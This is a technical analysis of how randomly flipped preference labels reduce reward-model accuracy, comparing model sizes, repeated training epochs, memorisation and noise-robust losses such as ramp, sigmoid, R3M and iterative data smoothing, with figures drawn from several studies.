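Part of the difference on held-out pairs could come from the measure itself, because a model with higher clean accuracy has more above-chance accuracy to lose. If flips removed a quarter of every model's above-chance accuracy, a model that started at 65% would retain 94.2% of its accuracy, and one that started at 80% would retain 90.6%. An effect of that size could explain the small differences on UltraFeedback and LMSYS.

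Differences in starting accuracy can't account for the large gaps between models. If OPT-350M started at 65% on HH-RLHF, it kept about half of its above-chance accuracy. Llama2-7B would have had to start at 87% to have kept the same share, which is implausible on a dataset where Anthropic's researchers agreed with the labels only 63% of the time. On SafeRLHF, if OPT-350M started at 70%, Llama2-7B would have kept a larger share even if it had started at 100%.

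The losses on SafeRLHF also do not fit the effective sample size rule. Larger models gain less from extra data, so a 7-billion-parameter model should lose about 6 points, the low end of the predicted range, and a smaller model about 12, the high end. Assuming that all the models started at 75%, Llama2-7B lost 11.3 points, more than OPT-350M (5.6) or TinyLlama-1B (4.2).

Something besides the loss of information must have hurt Llama2-7B. Memorisation may have contributed, but the capacity to memorise alone doesn't explain the result, because Llama2-7B-chat has the same architecture and number of parameters and retained 92.7%.

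A badly tuned training run is another possible explanation. Shen and colleagues don't report learning rates or the number of seeds, and a learning rate that suits a small model can be too high for a large one. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) also found that Bradley-Terry training was more prone to overfitting and instability than training by regression.

In the same paper, model family had a large effect on accuracy even without added noise. Two of its Bradley-Terry reward models were about the same size, but the one built on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 scored 54.5% on RewardBench and the one built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 76.1%. Increasing size within a family from roughly 2 billion parameters to between 7 and 9 billion added much less, from 2.3 to 4.3 points across three generations of Gemma and one of Qwen. OPT, TinyLlama and Llama 2 were trained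 separately on different text, so a difference between them could easily be due to family rather than size.

### The effect of earlier chat training

Llama2-7B-chat is a version of Llama2-7B that Meta trained further to hold conversations, partly through RLHF. It retains 13.8 points more than the base model on HH-RLHF, 5.8 more on SafeRLHF and 0.3 more on UltraFeedback, but 2.2 less on LMSYS.

The gain on HH-RLHF may come from the chat model's earlier training on part of that dataset. Shen and colleagues make the general point that a preference dataset should carry less new information for a model already trained on it with RLHF. Such a model has less to learn from the pairs, so it depends less on correct labels.

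Since Llama2-7B may have had a bad run, TinyLlama-1B is probably the safer comparison. The chat model beats it by 2.6 points on HH-RLHF, which the chat model had already seen, and trails it by 1.8 to 3.7 points on the other three datasets. This is the pattern one would expect if that earlier exposure helped.

Exposure to HH-RLHF is a weaker explanation for the 5.8-point gain over the base model on SafeRLHF. Chat training might help more generally by making good and bad responses easier to tell apart, as instruction tuning seemed to do in Im and Li's experiment. With clean labels, the advantage may be small. Shen and colleagues cite OpenAI's observation that 6-billion-parameter reward models were of similar quality whether they were built on a base model or an instruction-tuned one.

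A curve showing the effect of size should not include both base and chat models, because at 7 billion parameters the difference between the two versions on HH-RLHF is larger than any difference between sizes in the table.

### A 2-billion-parameter model against an 86-million-parameter one

Wu's evidence that larger models tolerate more flipped labels is that the mean reward margin halves at a flip rate of 32.6% for Gemma-2-2B, compared with 16.3% for DeBERTa. The standard deviation across seeds is 3.2 points for Gemma and 0.4 for DeBERTa. With only three Gemma runs, a standard deviation of 3.2 means that the margin can't have halved at a flip rate much below 28% in any of them, so a single outlier didn't create the gap.

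A margin that shrinks more slowly doesn't guarantee that accuracy falls more slowly. Wu plots accuracy curves for Gemma and DeBERTa and reports the same pattern in both: accuracy holds up at flip rates that shrink the margin a great deal. He gives no accuracy figures for Gemma in the text. His claim that accuracy is "virtually unchanged" where the margin halves is too loose to show that Gemma is more robust than DeBERTa, which lost 4.5 points at a 30% flip rate, because he also applies it to DeBERTa's loss where its own margin halves.

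The two models also differ in several ways that could affect the result:

| | DeBERTa-v3-base | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 86 million | 2 billion |
| Architecture | encoder: each word is read with the words on both sides of it | decoder: each word is read with the words before it |
| Pretraining task | spotting words that another model has replaced | predicting the next word |
| Learning rate | 0.00002, with a gradual warm-up | 0.00001, no warm-up listed |
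| Seeds | 5 | 3 |
| Pairs per update | 48 | 48 |
| Epochs | 1 | 1 |

The learning rate is the most worrying entry because Gemma's lower rate may have kept its clean margins small. Wu could test this by training both DeBERTa and Gemma at several learning rates and seeing whether the halving points move.

Wu considers the link between capacity and robustness underexplored. He notes that production reward models typically have from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, and that they might tolerate more corruption "if the scaling trend continues". He also warns that larger models might learn subtler shortcuts that hide the damage. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the accuracy figures for HH-RLHF don't continue it, since DeBERTa lost less accuracy than any of the four larger models Shen and colleagues tested. But the training procedures differed, so this doesn't show that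 smaller models are more robust.

### Comparisons within one family

Comparing several sizes from one model family removes many of these differences. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained reward models with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters from the Pythia family of open models. A separate 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model supplied the preferences, so the researchers knew the correct label for every pair. They trained every size on 46,000 prompts for five epochs at the same learning rate, once with correct labels and once with 25% of the labels wrong.

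Coste and colleagues then used each reward model to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses and scored the picks with the gold model. With 25% of the labels wrong, larger reward models still led to better picks. This doesn't show that noise harms larger models less, because they also pick better when labels are clean. Measuring tolerance requires knowing how much noise lowers performance at each size. The paper plots gold scores by size with and without noise, but for pairwise accuracy it gives only a range of 60 to 75% covering the trained reward models.

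In one of their comparisons, responses picked by the average score of five reward models, trained on the same noisy labels with different seeds, beat those picked by a single model 57.7% of the time at 7 million parameters, 57.8% at 44 million and 72.3% at 1.3 billion. Averaging removes errors that vary from seed to seed, so the 1.3-billion-parameter models probably made more of these errors among the top-scoring responses. The cause could be five epochs of training on wrong labels, or the heavy selection, which favours responses that a single model overrates. It isn't possible to tell how much the noise contributed without the same figure for 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on clean labels.

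*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* has a design better suited to the question. It trains Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters on both clean and noisy labels. At each size, the clean and noisy runs use the same starting weights, order of pairs and evaluation responses. Training lasts one epoch, with a learning rate chosen in pilot runs. The paper also trains a 4-billion-parameter model, but only on clean labels.

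They measure the gold reward of the selected responses and report how well a predicted curve fits its growth with the amount of data. With best-of-N selection, noise lowers the share of variation that the curve explains from 99.2% to 95.1% for the smaller model, and from 98.9% to 96.3% for the larger. The larger model's results fit the curve slightly better under noise, but a model could fit it perfectly and still have lost a lot of reward. The noise is also concentrated on close pairs, unlike uniform flips.

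The researchers could get much closer to an answer without training any new models. They already have gold scores and reward model scores for 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts. They could compute pairwise accuracy from these scores, with no human errors in the test labels. Comparing the models trained on clean and noisy labels at each size would then show which size lost more accuracy to this kind of noise.

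### Results at 7 billion parameters and above

Evidence on larger models comes mostly from studies that each tested one size. Afsharrad and colleagues trained only one model with noisy labels, Llama-3.1-8B. At the equivalent of a 25% flip rate, it kept 75% of its above-chance accuracy on RewardBench and 84% on RM-Bench. DeBERTa, a much smaller model, would keep about 80% at that rate, by linear interpolation between Wu's results at 20% and 30%, so Llama was not clearly better or worse. Llama was trained on far fewer pairs, which fits the idea that larger models need less data, but the loss, the number of epochs and the tests also differed.

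A single comparison of two model sizes can mislead. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports how noisy rewards affect reinforcement learning in Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. It doesn't involve training a reward model, but it compares sizes in the same way. At 40% noise, the larger model first reached a peak score of 0.769, against 0.804 for the smaller one, so the smaller model looked more robust. After the researchers added more runs of the larger model, its average peak rose to about 0.817, above the smaller model's. They had no matching extra runs for the smaller model and declined to call either size more robust. The table from Shen and colleagues also has one figure per model, so it could be just as sensitive to extra runs.

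### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would use base models from a single family, such as Qwen3 at 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, so that chat training and differences in pretraining don't affect the comparison. Researchers would train all four sizes for one epoch on the same pairs with the same labels flipped. They would tune the learning rate separately for each size and check it again at a high flip rate, since the best learning rate for clean labels may be too high for noisy ones.

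The flip rates should include 40% and 45%, where a difference in data needs would be much easier to see. Suppose that a small model loses 1.7 points each time the data halve, as Wu's DeBERTa results suggest, and that a larger one loses only 1 point. The effective sample size rule then predicts these losses:

| Flip rate | Smaller model loses | Larger model loses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 points | 1.5 points | 1.0 point |
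| 30% | 4.5 points | 2.6 points | 1.9 points |
| 40% | 7.9 points | 4.6 points | 3.3 points |
| 45% | 11.3 points | 6.6 points | 4.7 points |

A few unlucky seeds could hide the difference between model sizes at a 20% flip rate, but it should be visible at 45%, even though accuracy also varies more between runs when the labels carry so little information. Testing four sizes at six flip rates (0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 45%) with five seeds per combination requires 120 training runs, three times as many as Wu used for his uniform-flip curves.

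The researchers should report clean accuracy and the share of above-chance accuracy that survives, because the four sizes will probably start from different accuracies.

Training each model on a smaller set of unflipped pairs, matched to the effective sample size at each flip rate, could also show why size helps or hurts. If a large model does about as well when trained on the full flipped set as on the matching unflipped subset, the flips are mainly reducing the information it gets. If it does clearly worse with the flipped set, and the gap widens with model size, larger models are probably memorising the wrong labels. Small models need the same check, because the rule for effective sample size is only approximate and could be off by a similar amount at every model size.

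## What do repeated passes over the flipped labels do to the curve?

Repeated passes can let a reward model memorise flipped labels, which should make accuracy fall at lower flip rates. The size of the effect is unknown because no published experiment seems to vary both the flip rate and the number of epochs for a reward model built on a language model. Indirect evidence is mixed. Several teams have found that reward models get worse after the first epoch even without injected flips, but a model that Afsharrad and colleagues trained on noisy labels for five epochs showed little sign of memorising them.

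### From shared patterns to individual labels

At the start of training, every reward margin is close to zero, so the Bradley-Terry loss pulls on every pair with a strength of 0.5. If 30% of the labels are flipped in a large group of similar pairs on which all annotators agree, the 70% that are still correct pull the model towards the better response, and the other 30% pull it away. The net pull is 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.2 per pair, which is weaker than the 0.5 from clean labels but still towards the better response.

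As the margin grows, the correct labels pull on it less and the flipped ones pull on it more. At 0.85, the ideal margin for a 30% flip rate, each correct label pulls with a strength of 0.3 and each flipped one with 0.7. There are seven correct labels for every three flipped ones, so the pulls cancel and training stops changing the margin for the group as a whole. At that point, the flipped pairs account for 59% of the remaining loss. At the ideal margin for a 10% flip rate, they account for 71%.

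The model can reduce this loss further only by treating the flipped pairs differently from similar pairs, which requires using details that occur in only one pair, such as an unusual name. Learning such a detail during the first epoch doesn't lower the loss on later pairs, because they don't contain it. In the second epoch the same pair returns, and the loss falls because the model can use the name to predict the flipped label. The model can also memorise correct labels, which still have some loss left, but this does less harm because they agree with the shared pattern.

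The two stages overlap in practice. Subtle patterns take many pairs to learn, and a model may still be learning them when it starts to memorise.

### The straight-line limit

Memorising flipped labels lowers test accuracy only if it affects predictions on new pairs. A network could in principle tie each wrong label to a detail so specific that no new pair contains it. It would then fit every flipped label in the training set without lowering the accuracy curve.

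The straight line in the earlier comparison of curves comes from a model at the other extreme, which copies the label of the most similar training pair. Its accuracy is 1 − η if that training pair always has the same true answer as the test pair.

Taking a majority vote among more of the most similar training pairs bends the line back towards a step. The table shows the accuracy of this vote, assuming that all of those pairs have the same correct answer as the new pair.

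| Training pairs consulted | η = 10% | η = 20% | η = 30% | η = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| 5 | 99% | 94% | 84% | 68% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 85% |

Memorisation has a similar effect in a reward model if it gives the closest training pairs more influence over each prediction, even though the model doesn't count votes from a fixed number of pairs. Suppose that after a second epoch, Wu's DeBERTa model copied a single label for a quarter of its predictions and pooled evidence as before for the rest. At a flip rate of 30%, it would keep 66% of its above-chance accuracy instead of 74%, lowering its accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. At 10%, the drop would be about 0.7 points. Experiments looking for the effect should therefore include flip rates around 30% as well as low ones.

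### Second epochs without injected flips

Developers learned early to stop training reward models after one pass over the data. According to *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024), OpenAI noted in its 2022 work on InstructGPT that a reward model's test loss can rise after the first pass.

*Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on its language model of that name, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" when reward models make a second pass over the same data, and attributes it to high memorisation. Cohere therefore trained in two stages on different data. It relabelled about 4 million lower-quality examples with a group of reward models and trained on them for one epoch, then trained on about 350,000 high-quality examples at a much lower learning rate.

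Cohere also trained on probabilities instead of recorded wins, with 0.999 for the most trusted labels and 0.5 for the most trusted ties. This limits how far one pair can push the model. With a target of 0.9, a pair stops pushing the margin up once it reaches 2.2, whereas a recorded win keeps pushing however large the margin gets. The finished reward model scores 92.7% on RewardBench, but Cohere gives no figures for the collapse and doesn't say whether it appeared in accuracy or in loss. The report therefore supports training for one epoch but doesn't show how much harm a second one does.

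In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) report much smaller drops. They trained reward models based on Llama-3.2-1B on two datasets in which people judged responses to their own prompts. On PRISM (57,900 pairs), accuracy fell from 65% after one epoch to 63% after three. On the English part of Community Alignment (137,000 pairs), it fell from 72% to 69%. In both cases the model lost about 13 or 14% of its above-chance accuracy. They kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, so the end of the first epoch reasonably approximates a separate one-epoch run.

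The timing of the memorising is visible in the training loss, which drops sharply at the start of each new epoch, when the model begins to see pairs again. This pattern persisted in five runs of ten epochs, which Verhoeven and colleagues take as a sign that the model had memorised all its training data. Validation scores were substantially worse in longer runs.

These drops may understate the risk for other reward models. Verhoeven and colleagues used LoRA, a technique that trains only small added matrices, in this case about 2% of the model's parameters. Most of the earlier research they cite finds that models memorise less with LoRA than when all their weights are trained.

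The amount of repetition within an epoch also varies between datasets. In Community Alignment, users pick the best of four responses, and each choice produces three pairs with the same winner, so a model sees the winning response three times per epoch. If an experimenter flips these pairs independently, the correct labels will often outnumber the wrong ones, but if the user picked the wrong response, all three pairs label that response the winner.

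A dataset can contain wrong labels even when no flips have been injected. Memorising these labels could cause some of the accuracy loss after the first epoch, and a second pass might reduce accuracy more on a dataset with more of them.

### Softening the labels between epochs

Zhu and colleagues explain the overfitting with a small example. Three options have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first with the second 1,000 times, but the first with the third only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the third option has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison. If it wins, the loss keeps falling as its score rises, so full training pushes its score above the first option's without limit. A 30% flip rate would raise the third option's chance of winning to 41%. Real preference data consists largely of such one-off comparisons, although a language model can also learn from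 similar pairs.

Stopping early avoids the mistake. Zhu and colleagues prove that after one step of training from equal scores, the difference between two options' scores depends only on each option's wins minus its losses. The first option wins about 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with the second, for a balance of 462, and one defeat by the third hardly changes that. With 30% of the labels flipped, the balance would be about 185, still more than enough to avoid the mistake. But early stopping also puts the second option far below the third, although their true rewards are equal, because the second was compared many more times with a stronger opponent.

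Their remedy, iterative data smoothing, lets training continue but changes the labels along the way:

1. Give each recorded preference a target probability of 1.
2. Train the reward model for one epoch on the current targets.
3. Replace each target with (1 − β) × the old target + β × the model's own probability for that preference.
4. Return to step 2 with the new targets.

Zhu and colleagues set β to 0.7 for language models. Suppose that after the first epoch the model gives a flipped label a probability of 30%. The new target is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, which makes the pair almost a tie. If the model's probability stays at 30%, the next update lowers the target to 0.36, which in effect reverses the flip. If the model instead gives a correct label a probability of 70%, the target moves to 0.79 and then to 0.73, so it still favors the correct response.

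The algorithm relies on the model's predictions, so it also weakens a correct label when the model gets that pair wrong. It doesn't help with a flipped label that the model has already memorised, because if the model gives that label a probability of 90%, the new target would still be 0.93. The method should therefore work best when the first epoch has taught the model the shared patterns but few individual labels.

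Too much smoothing can also remove the signal. In the mathematical version of the algorithm, the scores and targets stop changing only when all scores are equal and every target is one half, so the signal eventually fades. The accuracy guarantee applies only while β multiplied by the number of updates remains far below 1. A β of 0.7 breaks that condition at the first update, so only the experiments support using the method with language models.

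Zhu and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true preferences and had it label conversations from HH-RLHF. They then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. With standard training, the test loss began to rise after one or two epochs, but with smoothing it kept falling until training converged. After each epoch, they restored the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with the lowest validation loss, because a bad set of targets could otherwise do lasting damage.

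The experiment measures loss, which can rise while accuracy stays the same. If a model orders 70% of pairs correctly with margins of 0.85, tripling all its margins leaves accuracy at 70% but raises the loss from 0.61 to 0.84, which is worse than guessing. The experiment shows that standard training harms the model's probabilities after an epoch or two, and that smoothing prevents this. It doesn't show how either method changes an accuracy curve, and Zhu and colleagues didn't vary the amount of noise.

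### Which pairs the model memorises

To measure memorisation one pair at a time, Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models for three epochs on different subsets of each dataset. Each pair was in the training data of 20 models and absent from that of the other five. Its memorisation score is

average probability of the recorded preference when the pair is in training − the same average when it isn't

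If models trained on a pair assign the recorded preference a probability of 95% and the other models assign it 60%, the score is the difference, 0.35. Verhoeven and colleagues split the data by user, so a model couldn't learn a person's tastes from one conversation and apply them to a held-out one.

The models mainly memorised easy pairs, in which users had a clear preference, rather than close calls, where general rules don't help. A large gap between the user's ratings of the two responses strongly predicted that a model would fit the pair in training, but was a much weaker predictor that it would get the pair right when held out. Wang and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a reward model only on the pairs with the strongest preferences. The training loss quickly fell to zero, and the model learned surface patterns.

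The training loss may partly explain the PRISM result. For that dataset, Verhoeven and colleagues added a term based on the gap between the user's ratings. The term is meant to widen the difference in scores within clear pairs, so it adds pressure to fit those pairs. Community Alignment had no such ratings, so its loss lacked the term, and the finding was the same. However, the researchers had to estimate the strength of preferences there from prompts that several users had answered.

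Reward models also had to memorise exceptions to their heuristics. They judged new pairs well when the longer or more compliant response was preferred, but when a brief answer or a refusal was preferred, they judged the pair well only if it had appeared in training.

Flipping creates many exceptions of this kind, since it makes the shorter response win wherever the longer one used to. It also affects easy pairs as often as hard ones. Reversed easy pairs affect the model especially strongly, so models may well use much of their capacity for memorisation on them. This is a prediction, because Verhoeven and colleagues injected no flips, but their score would be a good way to test it. Models that hadn't trained on a flipped easy pair should give its false label a low probability, so a high score would be a clear sign of memorisation.

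In a partial repeat of the PRISM experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model memorised slightly more than the 1-billion-parameter one, and its performance on held-out pairs improved only a little. The same pairs tended to have high scores in both models.

### Five epochs on noisy labels

The most direct evidence on repeated passes over noisy labels comes from Afsharrad and colleagues, who redrew up to 100% of the HelpSteer2 labels at random. Over five epochs, they tracked how well the model fitted its training labels and how well it did on clean validation pairs. Both got worse as they redrew more labels, and they conclude that the model can't extract useful signal from purely random labels. They argue against memorisation only for their other kind of noise, in which they moved labels up or down by one level. With more of this noise, the model fitted its training labels less well but did about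 equally well at validation. A model that memorised the noise would have fitted its training labels well and done worse at validation.

When labels are redrawn at random, the fit to the training labels also helps show whether the model is memorising them, especially in the run where every label was redrawn. That run had no preferences left to learn, so the model could have fitted its training data much better only by memorising it, and its training results barely improved in five epochs. In the runs with less noise, a poor fit is weaker evidence against memorisation, because noise worsens the fit even if the model memorises some of the wrong labels.

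Afsharrad and colleagues also trained a related model, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B, for five epochs on clean labels with the same loss, and its results give a rough benchmark for memorisation. It predicted the exact level of 29.7% of the test judgements. A label redrawn from seven levels matches any given prediction one time in seven. With half the labels redrawn, a model that did equally well and memorised nothing would therefore match about 22% of its training labels. A clearly higher figure would indicate memorisation, but they show the training results of the noisy runs only as plotted curves.

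The related model did memorise clean labels. It predicted the exact level of 60.2% of its training judgements, twice its rate on the test set. Five epochs left this large gap on clean labels but had little effect on random ones, which is odd. The findings of Verhoeven and colleagues suggest one explanation. If a model mainly memorises pairs it already finds easy, it needs real preferences to make some pairs easy first. If so, a dataset with 20 or 30% of its labels flipped could be easier to memorise than a fully random one, because its shared patterns are still intact.

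The accuracy curve from these runs also stays well above the straight line, so five epochs did not make this model copy single labels. However, Afsharrad and colleagues chose their checkpoints by accuracy on clean validation pairs, so the reported scores may come from before the fifth epoch and would then not show any later damage.

A comparison with Wu's one-epoch curve can't show the effect of repeated passes, since the model, data and loss also differ. Even a comparison within a single experiment needs an unflipped run at every number of epochs. Otherwise, the two or three points that Verhoeven and colleagues' models lost without any flips would look like sensitivity to noise.

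### Averaging models that saw the same flips

Combining several training runs might remove some of the damage if they memorise different things. *WARM* (2024) reports that averaging the scores of several reward models does not improve robustness to label noise, and proposes averaging their weights instead. The runs start from the same pretrained model but differ in training settings and in the order of the pairs. With 25% of the labels corrupted, the weight-averaged model memorised fewer of the wrong labels than the models with averaged scores did.

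All the runs train on the same flipped labels, so if each has memorised a wrong label, averaging their scores won't correct it. Coste and colleagues got better picks by averaging the scores of five reward models trained with 25% of the labels wrong, but the improvement could have come from removing errors that differ between runs.

A simplified network shows why averaging the weights of several runs might reduce the effect of memorised labels more than averaging their scores. Suppose that one run out of six has learned to recognise an unusual name and raise the score when it appears. Averaging the six scores leaves a sixth of that effect. Averaging the weights leaves only a thirty-sixth, because it divides by six both the connection that recognises the name and the one that passes the result on to the score. A pattern that all six runs have learned in the same way keeps its full effect. Real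 networks are more complicated, and the advantage disappears if the runs memorise a label through the same connections.

### Early stopping with noisy validation labels

A developer can also limit memorisation by saving checkpoints during training and keeping the one with the highest validation accuracy. The validation labels usually come from the same annotators as the training labels, so they can be wrong too. Random errors in them shrink every checkpoint's measured above-chance accuracy by the same factor, as errors in test labels do. The best checkpoint still scores highest on average, so early stopping can work without clean labels.

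Selecting checkpoints on noisy labels takes far more validation pairs, though. Suppose that accuracy falls by 3 points in the second epoch and that the two checkpoints disagree on 20% of pairs. With 2,000 correctly labelled validation pairs, the standard error of the difference is about 1 point, so the drop is easy to see. If 30% of those labels are wrong, the measured drop shrinks to 1.2 points while the standard error stays the same, and a developer would need 12,500 pairs to see the drop as clearly. Researchers who select checkpoints on clean labels, as Afsharrad and colleagues did, may therefore report a flatter curve than a developer with only noisy labels could achieve.

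Validation loss reveals memorisation earlier than accuracy does, because memorisation makes a model overconfident before it changes many rankings. But stopping at the lowest loss may end training before the model learns subtler patterns, because when 30% of the validation labels are wrong, the loss penalises any confidence above 70%, even on pairs that the model orders correctly.

At best, a stopping rule keeps the model close to the curve that the effective sample size allows, because it cannot recover the information that the flips removed. It also fails to catch mistakes that the annotators make consistently. If they favour responses with broken web addresses in both the training and validation labels, validation accuracy will keep rising as the model learns to favour such responses too.

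## Can a different loss or model type flatten the curve?

A different loss can make the accuracy curve much flatter when a model trained the standard way has memorised the flipped labels. Changing the loss helps less when the Bradley-Terry model trains for only one epoch, especially at flip rates below 30%. Some alternative models are more accurate than the standard one without any flips, so they can look robust even if flips reduce their accuracy just as much.

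In Wu's experiments, DeBERTa lost only 4.5 points of accuracy at a flip rate of 30% after one epoch of standard training. Changing the loss could recover at most those 4.5 points, and probably fewer, because part of the drop comes from information that the flips destroyed. A different loss might recover more for a model like Llama2-7B, which lost more accuracy in Shen and colleagues' experiments than missing information seems to explain.

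### Losses that weaken the pull of wrong labels

Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a flipped label produces the largest gradient when the model is confident in the true preference. If the model scores the better response 3 points higher, the gradient with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of 0.95.

Nishimori and colleagues tested three losses without this property. Here m is the score of the response labelled as preferred minus the score of the other one:

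- sigmoid loss: ℓ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^m)
- ramp loss: ℓ(m) = max(0, min(1, ½ − m/2))
- unhinged loss: ℓ(m) = 1 − m

All three are symmetric, meaning that ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) equals the same constant K for every m. At a flip rate of η, the average loss on a pair is therefore

(1 − η)ℓ(m) + ηℓ(−m) = (1 − 2η)ℓ(m) + ηK

For any η below 50%, random flips multiply the average clean loss by a positive number and add a constant, so a model with a lower average loss than another on clean labels also has a lower one on noisy labels. The best model is therefore the same with and without flips, even if the network is too simple to represent the true preferences.

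For the Bradley-Terry loss, ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, so the average loss at flip rate η is ℓ(m) + ηm. The extra term penalises large correct margins, so flips can lead a model with too little capacity to misorder responses.

This guarantee concerns the average over all possible flips, whereas a real dataset contains one fixed set of flips that a network can memorise. The shape of the loss affects memorisation more than its symmetry does. The sigmoid loss has a gradient with respect to the margin of magnitude 0.25 at a margin of zero, but only 0.045 at a margin of 3 or −3. For the ramp loss, the magnitude is 0.5 between −1 and 1 and zero outside that range. A flipped label that contradicts a confident model therefore has little or no effect on training, but neither does a correct label when the model is confidently wrong.

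Training with the sigmoid loss also makes the scores uncalibrated. If more than half the labels for a pair favour one response, the average loss keeps falling as that response's margin grows, so the ideal margin is infinite whether the share is 51% or 99%. The scores can still rank responses, but they no longer show how strong a preference is.

### The handwritten-digit experiment

Nishimori and colleagues compared these losses on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, with the larger digit counted as better. They drew 10,000 training labels from the Bradley-Terry model, using the digits as rewards, so an 8 is preferred to a 9 in 27% of comparisons and about 9% of the labels are wrong before any flips. They then flipped labels at random and trained a small image network for 100 epochs. The table gives the network's accuracy at picking the larger digit in 1,000 test pairs, averaged over five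 seeds. Brackets show the share of above-chance accuracy that remained after the flips.

| Loss | No flips | η = 10% | η = 20% | η = 30% | η = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 89.8% | 80.8% (77%) | 73.9% (60%) | 66.2% (41%) | 58.3% (21%) |
| Hinge (not symmetric) | 89.4% | 81.2% (79%) | 74.5% (62%) | 66.5% (42%) | 57.6% (19%) |
| Unhinged | 77.7% | 76.9% (97%) | 74.0% (87%) | 70.0% (72%) | 61.6% (42%) |
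| Ramp | 92.2% | 89.9% (95%) | 86.8% (87%) | 82.2% (76%) | 70.8% (49%) |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 88.9% (94%) | 85.6% (86%) | 80.9% (75%) | 68.8% (46%) |

The ramp loss beats the Bradley-Terry loss by 9 points at a flip rate of 10% and by 16 points at 30%. These gains are large, but the Bradley-Terry loss does unusually badly here. Its accuracy falls along almost exactly the straight line expected of a model that copies individual labels, which would keep 80, 60, 40 and 20% of its above-chance accuracy at flip rates of 10, 20, 30 and 40%. The network trained for 100 epochs on 10,000 pairs, so it probably memorised most of the flipped labels. Nishimori and colleagues don't report its accuracy on the training labels, which would show whether it did.

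The ramp and sigmoid curves closely resemble the one Wu measured with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. After one epoch, his DeBERTa model kept 95, 86 and 74% of its above-chance accuracy at flip rates of 10, 20 and 30%. The tasks are so different that the close match is partly luck. Still, symmetric losses may mainly prevent damage that stopping earlier would also prevent. The experiment needs a Bradley-Terry model stopped at its best validation accuracy as a control.

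The unhinged loss has the flattest curve at a 10% flip rate, but only because its accuracy is already low on clean labels. Its gradient is the same at every margin, so pairs that the network already orders correctly affect training as much as pairs it gets wrong, which may explain the low accuracy. It isn't clearly more accurate than the Bradley-Terry loss until the flip rate reaches 30%.

The sigmoid loss had a smaller advantage in the language-model experiments. Nishimori and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct directly on 20,000 preference pairs for one epoch and used GPT-4o-mini to compare its responses with reference responses. On UltraFeedback, flipping 40% of the labels lowered the win rate from 60.3% to 55.5% with DPO and from 63.3% to 60.7% with the sigmoid loss. On HH-RLHF, it fell from 84.5% to 79.6% with DPO and from 85.8% to 82.1% with the sigmoid loss. The standard deviations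 across ten sets of generated responses were 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points. These are win rates for chatbots, so they can't be plotted on an accuracy curve, but the smaller advantage after one epoch fits the idea that the sigmoid loss mostly protects against memorisation.

### An error term for each pair

A method called R3M, from Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, keeps the Bradley-Terry model but gives every training pair i its own error term, δᵢ:

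P(recorded preference) = σ(mᵢ + δᵢ)

The error term lets the model explain a surprising label as a mistake instead of changing its scores. Without a restriction, it could explain away every label, so the loss includes a penalty:

Lᵢ = −log σ(mᵢ + δᵢ) + λ|δᵢ|

For fixed scores, the best error term has a simple formula:

δᵢ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − mᵢ, 0)

With λ = 0.75, the error term is zero unless the model's margin is below −1.1, which means the model disagrees fairly strongly with the label. Below that point, δᵢ makes up the difference, and the pair's pull on the scores stays at 0.75. R3M is therefore equivalent to the Bradley-Terry loss with each pair's pull capped at λ. A flipped label on a pair with a true margin of 3 has a pull of 0.75 instead of 0.95, a much milder change than the sigmoid loss makes. A smaller λ would limit wrong labels more but also cap the pull of more correct ones.

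Bukharin and colleagues prove that R3M can recover the true rewards if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. Label-flip experiments don't meet this condition because they flip a fixed share of the labels. At a 10% flip rate, doubling the dataset doubles the number of wrong labels, so the error bound stops shrinking.

The R3M experiments don't provide a curve of reward model accuracy against flip rate. They trained Llama 2 7B for one epoch with 10% or 20% of the labels flipped at random, using either standard DPO or the R3M version, which includes error terms. Claude 3 judged the results on dialogue and summarisation, and R3M scored higher at both flip rates. Separate reward models were trained only for simulated robots, in experiments that used non-uniform label errors and measured the robots' performance.

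In a robot experiment by Bukharin and colleagues, reversing high-margin pairs was very harmful, in contrast to Wu's puzzling finding that it does little harm. The researchers reversed the 25% of pairs in each batch with the largest true reward gaps. With the standard loss, the three robots earned only 8 to 21% of the reward they earned when trained on the true reward. R3M, which caps the influence of such pairs, helped only a little, raising the range to 16 to 26%.

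An error term becomes positive only when the model strongly contradicts the label, so the terms miss most errors on close pairs and don't measure how noisy a dataset is. On HH-RLHF, only 1.2% of them were above zero, although the agreement between crowdworkers and researchers implied that perhaps a quarter of the labels were wrong.

### Correcting the loss with a known flip rate

If a developer knows the flip rate, Natarajan and colleagues' method can remove its effect on the average loss. Nishimori and colleagues use the same correction in a proof:

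corrected loss = ((1 − η)ℓ(m) − ηℓ(−m)) / (1 − 2η)

Averaged over the flips, this equals the clean loss. For the Bradley-Terry loss, it simplifies to

ℓ(m) − ηm / (1 − 2η)

The second term corrects for the shrunken margins. But a flexible Bradley-Terry model trained on enough data already orders the pairs correctly, so the correction mainly changes the size of its margins and does little to improve its accuracy.

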